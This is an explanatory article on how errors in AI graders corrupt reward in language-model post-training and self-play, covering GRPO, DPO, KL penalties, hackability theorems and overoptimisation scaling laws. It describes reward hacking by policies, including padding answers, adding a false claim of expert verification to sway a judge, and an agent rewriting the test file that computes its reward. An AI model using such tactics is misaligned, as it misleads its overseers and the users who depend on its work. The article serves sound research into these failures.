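# Reward corruption from AI graders in self-play training, and the cost of correcting it

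## Graders, policies and self-play

Developers build a large language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training adjusts the model to make its answers correct, useful or safe. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a person or a short program, but increasingly it is a second AI model, and sometimes a copy of the model in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, points out that such errors become part of the model's behaviour, because training optimises for whatever earns reward and has no access to what the designers meant.

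The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The reference policy is the same model before this round of training. A grader is anything that gives an output a number, called the reward. The reward is an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality the designers want.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran this loop on small chat models, one of them Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each user instruction the policy wrote eight answers. A second language model gave each answer a quality score between 0 and 9. The update then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

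$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and its advantage $A_i$ sets how far the update pushes that answer's probability up or down. Suppose a grader gives only 1 or 0, and two of the eight answers get a 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two accepted answers have an advantage of about +1.7 and the six rejected ones about −0.6. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. After each update, the slightly altered policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats, here for up to 1,200 steps. This within-group comparison is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and is common in current work.

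### Three ways to optimise against a grader

The simplest way to use a grader leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n outputs, the grader scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This alone applies considerable optimisation. For example, if one in twenty of the policy's answers is of a kind that the grader ranks above all others, selection with n = 16 picks an answer of that kind about 56% of the time.

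Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves, by the loop just described. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of outputs $y$ to prompts $x$. The second, weighted by β, penalizes moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The value of β varies a lot in practice. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty, while *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.001.

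Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor a loop of fresh outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging that solution gives the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant for each prompt. A developer can therefore take a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected, and train the policy directly to make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. No grader runs during training, but someone or something has already chosen the winner of each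 pair, and if an AI model chose, its mistakes are in the data.

KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, a short reply and a long one. The reference policy gives the short reply 90% of the time, and the trained policy gives it 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if training had changed nothing, and about 1.76 if training had reversed the split to 10% short and 90% long. Outputs add most to the divergence when the reference policy rarely produced them and the trained policy produces them often.

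In the same example, if the grader gives 1 to long replies and 0 to short ones, the exact solution makes the long reply 45% likely at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% likely at β = 0.1.

### Kinds of grader

An answer checker extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a key. For code, a unit test runs the program and checks the result. Both give a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program computes. They take little compute and return the same score every time, but they can make mistakes. Cai and colleagues give the example of a crude checker that rejects "12/36" because its key is "1/3". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

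A reward model is a neural network that outputs a single score. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit the network so that the gap between two scores predicts the preference. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap means a person has about a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point gap means about an 88% chance.

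An LLM judge is a language model that reads an output and returns a verdict or a mark. Whether it has an answer key makes a large difference. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge given the question, the scoring criteria and the correct answer can recognise sound solutions that a rigid matching rule would miss. A reference-free judge has only the question and the submitted answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a reference-free judge to train a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the same problems. If a solution contains a flaw, such a judge may have to work out the right answer before it can tell whether the final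 line is still correct. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times per solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75. Averaging the votes reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

Reward models and judges are no longer clearly distinct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents a method that trains a language model to write good judgements, then uses them as the reward for another model.

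With a rubric, the judge answers yes or no to each of a list of weighted criteria written for the particular prompt, instead of giving one overall mark. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the score by adding the weights of the desirable criteria that the output meets to the weights of the undesirable ones that it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 for the correct dose, 3 for advice on when to see a doctor, and −2 for an invented citation. An answer with the right dose, no advice and no invented citation scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the best version of this approach achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over judges that gave one direct rating on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Rubrics also introduce a new source of error,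 since a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a poor answer if the list left out something important.

### Why developers use AI graders

Most developers prefer to have a program do the checking where one can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, advises making the task verifiable if at all possible. But many tasks are not verifiable. No program can settle whether an essay is well written or a research plan is sensible. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even in coding, passing the tests is only part of what a user wants. They add that the code should also be maintainable, and that the agent should not pass the tests by subverting what the user asked for.

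People could grade such outputs, but it would be slow and usually expensive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that an AI agent's single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which nobody can read and assess as fast as training requires. Short outputs are quicker to read, but there are too many of them. Liu and colleagues report training for 1,200 steps with a batch of 1,024, which implies well over a million graded answers in one run. One person spending a minute on each answer would need about ten working years to grade them all.

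An AI grader finishes this work in days, but it takes compute to run. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a general shift in the research literature from programs that check mathematics and code to LLM judges with weighted rubrics.

### How often a grader is wrong

Two rates describe a grader that either accepts or rejects. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Here is an invented grader with 100 outputs to mark:

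| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The grader's true-positive rate is 36/40, or 90%, and its false-positive rate is 12/60, or 20%. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is a different figure, 12/48, or 25%, and it depends on how good the policy is. If only 10 of the 100 outputs had been correct, the same grader would have accepted 9 correct and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewarded outputs would have been wrong.

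For training, the gap between the two rates matters a good deal. A correct output earns 0.9 on average from this grader and a wrong one 0.2. Cai and colleagues prove the general form, in which the expected reward is a straight-line function of correctness:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{correctness}$$

A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. While TPR is higher than FPR, the average update still favours correct answers, but a narrower gap between them weakens the training signal. Measured gaps differ widely between graders. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi list a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, a gap of about 0.90. They also list an LLM grader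 that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, a gap of about 0.50.

All of this assumes that the grader's errors are random, whatever the output looks like. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on wording and format. A policy can learn to produce the wording that triggers these errors. This can lead to overoptimisation, the stage of training when the grader's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

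### Self-play with and without rules

In self-play, copies of the policy supply its opponents, partners, tasks or verdicts. The idea became well known through board games. *SPADE* (2026) traces it from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated a human Go champion, to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves. It also has a perfect grader, because the rules of chess determine who won, however oddly the program plays.

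Unlike chess, open-ended language tasks have no rules that determine the winner. When two copies of a model disagree about an essay or a legal question, an AI grader has to judge which is right, and its errors enter the training loop. How they enter depends on the roles the copies take.

In the most direct arrangement, the model judges its own answers. It writes several, grades them, and trains on the result, for instance by using the best and worst as the accepted and rejected answers for DPO. The Self-Rewarding Language Models of Yuan and colleagues (2024), which *SPADE* describes, use this kind of preference data, and each round is meant to improve the model as both writer and judge. A cruder variant uses no judge and treats the model's most frequent answer as correct.

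In debate, two copies of a model argue before a judge. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one copy solved a mathematics problem and the other criticised the solution, then a separate, frozen judge voted. If the solver's reward was 0.75, the critic's was 0.25. The two copies shared weights and differed only in their prompts, so every update trained both roles.

Training with a simulated partner is more like ordinary chatbot use. The policy might play an airline's service agent while another model plays a customer who wants a refund, and a grader scores the finished conversation. The grader may be reliable, for example if it is a program that checks whether the refund went through. But the simulated customer's patience and honesty can differ from a real customer's, so a tactic that works in training may fail with people.

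Finally, one copy of a model can set tasks for another. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a single model as both Challenger, which writes questions, and Solver, which answers them. The Solver is trained to maximise the reward and the Challenger to minimise it, which pushes the questions towards what the Solver cannot yet do. Under that rule alone, the Challenger does as well with an unanswerable question as with a hard one. Other designs therefore reward questions of medium difficulty. In Self-Questioning Language Models, another system that *SPADE* covers, the proposer does best with problems that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

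An invented question also has no answer key. To supply one, *Search Self-play* (2025) has the proposer build its questions from documents it retrieves with a search tool, and checks each answer against those documents before the solver sees the question. *Self-Questioning Language Models* has no such outside source and uses the solver's majority vote as the key.

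## What reward corruption is and how optimisation magnifies it

An AI grader can give high marks to an output that deserves low ones, whereas the rules of chess always determine the right winner. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formally models this problem, with simpler machines in mind. One of its examples is an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score while it lost every race. Another example is an imaginary household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reward.

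The model starts from the usual description of reinforcement learning. There is a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ in state $s$ into the observed reward $\hat R(s)$:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

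In most states $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns every reward into 1. The agent sees only the observed reward $\hat R$, while the designers care about the true reward $\dot R$. Reward corruption is a systematic difference between the two. For a language model, a state can be a prompt together with a finished output, and $\hat R$ is the grader's mark.

An agent performs well in this model if it has low regret, which is the amount of true reward it misses compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the environments it might be in. Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if any true reward and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

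A case with two answers shows why. A grader gives answer A a 1 and answer B a 0. The marks would be the same whether A is perfect, B is worthless and the grader is accurate, or A is worthless, B is perfect and the grader reverses everything. A policy that picks A with probability $p$ earns a true reward of $p$ in the first situation and $1-p$ in the second, so in one of them it loses at least 0.5, which is half of what the worst possible policy loses. Collecting more marks from the same grader doesn't help, because both situations produce the same marks. The general proof pairs every environment with a mirror image in this way.

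Nobody expects a grader to reverse everything, so Everitt and colleagues also try much more favourable assumptions: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and states with high true reward are plentiful. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret of $1 - 1/N$ per step, where $N$ is the number of states at risk of corruption. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. A Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. It chooses a state with the observed reward that best indicates a high true reward, but a corrupt state can show the same observed reward.

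Whether an agent can overcome reward corruption depends on where its evidence comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it gets no evidence to contradict an inflated reading. Everitt and colleagues describe decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can also learn about a state without visiting it, for instance by watching a supervisor's choices or receiving an occasional careful human evaluation. If at most $q$ states give corrupt evidence, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. With $q = 2$, observations from five states are enough, because at least three are correct and form a majority. Average regret then falls to zero over time.

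This solution works only if the error depends on where the evidence comes from. Everitt and colleagues find that plausible for faulty sensors, but suggest that a supervisor's misjudgements probably call for different assumptions. An AI judge is more like a supervisor than a sensor. If one judge overrates the same flawed proof every time, sampling it five times does not provide five independent assessments, and using five judges with similar training may not either. A program that runs the code, or a person who checks the proof line by line, is closer to the safe state in the theorem.

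### Noise, hacking and tampering

Random noise also makes the observed reward differ from the true reward, but repeated grading averages out the noise and not the corruption. Most reinforcement learning methods tolerate noise, though they learn more slowly with it.

Corruption is a property of the grader, whereas reward hacking is something a policy does. A grader might overrate answers written in verse, and it would make no difference as long as the policy never wrote any. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer could rule hacking out in advance. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average reward from the grader. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

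$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The rewards are hackable if moving from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the grader's reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the owner rewards only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, and the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, the rewards are unhackable. They become hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room each day. A robot that cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, then earns an average of 0.6 a day and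 is worth 0.6 to the owner. One that cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom on five days out of ten earns only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is constant. The proof uses mixtures of the best policy and the worst one. Suppose another policy is worth as much as a mixture with 40% of the best policy by the true reward, and as much as a mixture with 60% of it by the grader. Then a mixture with 50% of the best policy is better than that policy by the true reward and worse by the grader, so the pair is hackable. The two rewards avoid this only if they agree about every policy. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, so the theorem applies to it, and no realistic grader meets the condition.

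Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts behaviour that earns a low reward from the grader but a high true reward, which training would be unlikely to find. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes won't stumble on a solution to climate change. Hackable rewards therefore don't guarantee that hacking will happen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It requires the grader's reward to correlate with the true reward in the situations a base policy produces, but allows the two to diverge anywhere else. A policy's behaviour counts as hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

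Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example by editing the memory that stores it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whose effects were visible. The corruption function covers both hacking and tampering. The distinction still matters for engineers, because restricting an agent's access to files can prevent some tampering but doesn't stop the agent from writing essays that seem better than they are.

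### Three hard cases

Suppose a judge favours long answers, and this preference is mostly accurate on the reference policy's outputs because long answers are often better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways the preference can fail. Length may improve answers only up to a point, and the policy then goes past it. Or length may never have improved answers, and informative answers just happen to be longer, so padding adds words without adding quality. In both cases the judge marks long, informative answers correctly and padded ones too highly, so the corruption lies in particular outputs rather than in the preference as a whole. If answers get longer after training, someone therefore has to check whether they are also better before treating the added length as evidence of hacking.

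Another difficult case is an answer that ends with the false claim that an expert has already verified it. The claim's only function is to change the verdict, but it isn't tampering in the narrow sense because it leaves the judge's weights and instructions untouched. Most people would call it tampering if a coding agent rewrote the test file that computes its reward. A judge processes the answer and its own instructions as one text, so the false claim falls somewhere between leaving the grader alone and rewriting it. Whether or not it counts as tampering, it is reward corruption, and a policy that learns to add it is hacking.

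Suppose the crude checker that rejects "12/36" because its key is "1/3" never accepts a wrong answer. Its reward is still corrupt, since a correct answer can earn nothing. It is also hackable in the strict sense, because a policy can earn more while being right less often. A policy that always writes "12/36" is always right and earns 0, while one that writes "1/3" half the time and nonsense otherwise is right half the time and earns 0.5. Yet the policy with the highest reward always writes "1/3" and is always right, so training against this checker may be slow, but its optimum is harmless. Rejecting good work mostly wastes effort, but if a checker accepts bad work, training can push the policy towards it.

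### A worked example

The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, from which DPO also starts, is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{score}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Take a single mathematics problem. The reference policy writes a correct solution with probability 0.3, and the grader scores it 0.9. With probability 0.001 it writes a flawed solution that happens to fool the grader and scores 1.0. The remaining outputs are plainly wrong and score 0.2. The ratio of flawed to correct solutions in the best policy is

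$$\frac{0.001}{0.3} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{1.0-0.9}{\beta}\right)$$

This is about 0.025 at β = 0.05, 1 at β = 0.0175 and 73 at β = 0.01. The full results are as follows:

| β | Correct | Flawed but convincing | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.411 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 92.9% | 0.5% | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.899 | 1.19 |
| 0.05 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.902 | 1.23 |
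| 0.0175 | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0.950 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.999 | 6.76 |

As β falls, the average score keeps rising, but the share of correct solutions climbs to about 99% and then collapses. Until β reaches 0.1, most of the gain comes from removing plainly wrong outputs, which the grader ranks correctly. After that, the score can only rise by replacing correct solutions with flawed ones that the grader scores 0.1 higher. So a grader can be right about 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs, and training can still lead almost entirely to the remaining 0.1%.

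The flawed solution overtakes the correct one when β falls below the score gap divided by the logarithm of how much more common the correct one was:

$$\beta^* = \frac{0.1}{\ln(0.3/0.001)} \approx 0.0175$$

Because of the logarithm, rarity gives only weak protection. If the flawed solution had been a thousand times rarer, with a probability of one in a million, the threshold would have fallen only to about 0.008.

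On a harder problem there may be no threshold. Suppose the correct solution has probability 0.0001 and everything else, including the grader, is unchanged. The flawed solution is then ten times as common as the correct one before training starts, and the grader also scores it higher, so the best policy writes it more often than the correct one at every value of β. At β = 0.05, the best policy was right 97.6% of the time on the easier problem. On this one it is right about 1.3% of the time and writes the flawed solution 98.7% of the time. A developer who tuned β on problems that the model could already solve would not see this failure.

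The formula gives the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before it. A policy also has to produce the flawed solution before training can reinforce it. If each answer has a 0.001 probability of being flawed in this way, roughly one in 125 groups of eight will contain such an answer. When one does appear, GRPO reinforces it strongly because it compares each answer's score with the rest of the group. If the flawed answer scores 1.0 and the other seven are correct and score 0.9, the flawed one has an advantage of about +2.6 and each correct one about −0.4. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a gap of 0.1 has the same effect here as a gap of 1 would.

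### Selection when errors follow a bell curve

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording doesn't specify how badly the measure fails, which depends on the kind of errors it has.

The mildest case is one in which the grader's score $U$ is the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$, where $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gao and colleagues prove that an output with score $u$ then has an expected true reward of

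$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[U]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

A high score comes partly from good work and partly from lucky grading error, in proportion to the variance of each. Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs then scores about 2.5 above average, and half of that, about 1.25, is a gain in quality. With 1,000 outputs, the top score is about 4.6 above average and the gain in quality is about 2.3. If the error's standard deviation is 2, only a fifth of any gain in score is a gain in quality.

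When the grader's errors are of this kind, true reward rises less than the score, but more selection always increases true reward, however noisy the grader is. These errors therefore cannot explain a fall in quality.

The same bell-curve model explains why researchers often measure optimisation by the square root of KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, whose main result concerns the number of comparisons behind a grader, consider outputs with normally distributed true rewards of standard deviation σ. For a policy with a KL budget of $K$, they show that the gain in true reward is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives

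$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. Best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of $\ln 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.84, which allows a gain of at most 1.92σ. Selection with a perfect grader gains about 1.77σ, so best-of-n comes close to the limit.

### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than on any exponential curve, and so much more slowly than on a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty offers little protection if the grader's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

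The policy does this by producing extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the policy's average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above a million from $10^{-18}$ to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. If scores instead follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, adding 10 to the average requires a divergence of at least 50.

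If the true reward has a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, such a policy gains almost no true reward. Its KL divergence is close to zero, and a tiny change in probabilities can only slightly change the average of a light-tailed reward. The score can grow without limit while the true reward stays where it was before training, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

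These results hold even if the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues need independence for other results, including the reassuring ones. If error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit. They also study selection, where a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. When errors are independent, raising the threshold keeps improving the selected outputs if the errors' tails are light enough, but eventually leaves them no better than average if the tails are heavy.

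Independence is a strong assumption. A grader's errors can average zero at every level of quality and still depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The grader is exact about very good and very bad outputs, but its error has standard deviation 2 on middling outputs, those between −1 and 1. Under a strict threshold, nearly everything selected is a middling output with a lucky error, because truly excellent outputs are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of the selection tends to 0. By direct calculation it tends to 1, the top of the middle band, but either way it stops growing. A judge that is reliable on clear cases and erratic on ordinary ones would have this problem.

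Kwa and colleagues tested whether real graders have heavy tails, using two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, at a KL divergence of about 13. That gain is small for such a large divergence, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

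LLM judges and rubrics usually have a maximum mark, and a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail, so this failure doesn't usually affect them. But the worked example also had a maximum mark, and the policy still ended up almost entirely wrong. Capping the score can also cause problems. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

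### Measuring the turning point

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Tracing a whole curve takes a great many judgements, which are expensive to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold-standard grader labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies from OpenAI's GPT-3 family against one of the smaller graders, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold-standard grader.

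With both methods the gold-standard score rose and then fell, while the small grader's score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold-standard score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the grader. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast true quality improves at the start and $b$ how strongly grader errors pull it down later. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

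| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| All gains gone at d = | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the improvement from best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 or about 148 outputs per prompt, and is gone by $d = 4$. For reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the improvement peaks at $d \approx 4.5$, a divergence of about 20, and is gone by $d \approx 12$.

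Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

Graders improved steadily with size. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed about the same across grader sizes while $b$ shrank, so a larger grader mostly delayed and softened the decline. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, graders of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave the same gold-standard score as training on them once, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

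A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its peak came at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two graders' scores was almost the same. This compares only two sizes, both small by present standards. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

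The result most relevant to conservative training concerns the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without one, then added penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the policy's score from the small grader but did not improve its gold-standard score. The penalty stopped the policy sooner along the same curve, much as ending the run early would have. They caution that this result could depend heavily on training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

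KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods, though. A policy can increase it by changing its wording in ways that affect neither grader's score, or make a small change that matters a lot. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold-standard score against the small grader's score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

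Gao and colleagues link the formulas to a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. Selecting lucky errors, as in the bell-curve model, lowers $a$ and makes gains smaller than they look, but it cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of $b$, to outputs unlike any in the grader's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible view. Open reward models seem to have light tails, and light-tailed independent errors would not produce a decline. They conclude that the errors are probably not independent, and that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make an answer worse.

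If the trouble comes from unfamiliar outputs, retraining the grader on the policy's latest outputs should help. Gao and colleagues derive the gain from the fitted formula, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up over rounds. Splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new grader for each, would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the final score. With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, four rounds would add about 2.5. They did not test this result, and it cannot hold for very many short rounds.

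A curve of average scores can hide what happens on a single question. In one example, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the small grader had 12 million parameters. With n = 10, selection picked "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the small grader and 0.48 from the gold-standard one. With n = 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which got 0.90 and −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold-standard grader scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold-standard grader is also a model with errors of its own, and those errors count as true reward in this experiment, so a policy that learned to exploit them would appear to be improving.

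### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even though they query no grader during training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the share of comparisons that the models won rose and then fell.

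The decline often started early. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got worse from then on. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers in a pair instead of an ever larger one, declined less, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline. The formula $d(a - b\ln d)$ fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these data whether the curve has the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n or the one they found for reinforcement learning.

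GPT-4 is also an AI judge and may share the biases under study, including length bias. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO that corrects for length, and it still overoptimised. The usual training statistics were little help in detecting this. How accurately a DPO or SLiC model ranked pairs of answers was almost unrelated to how well it wrote.

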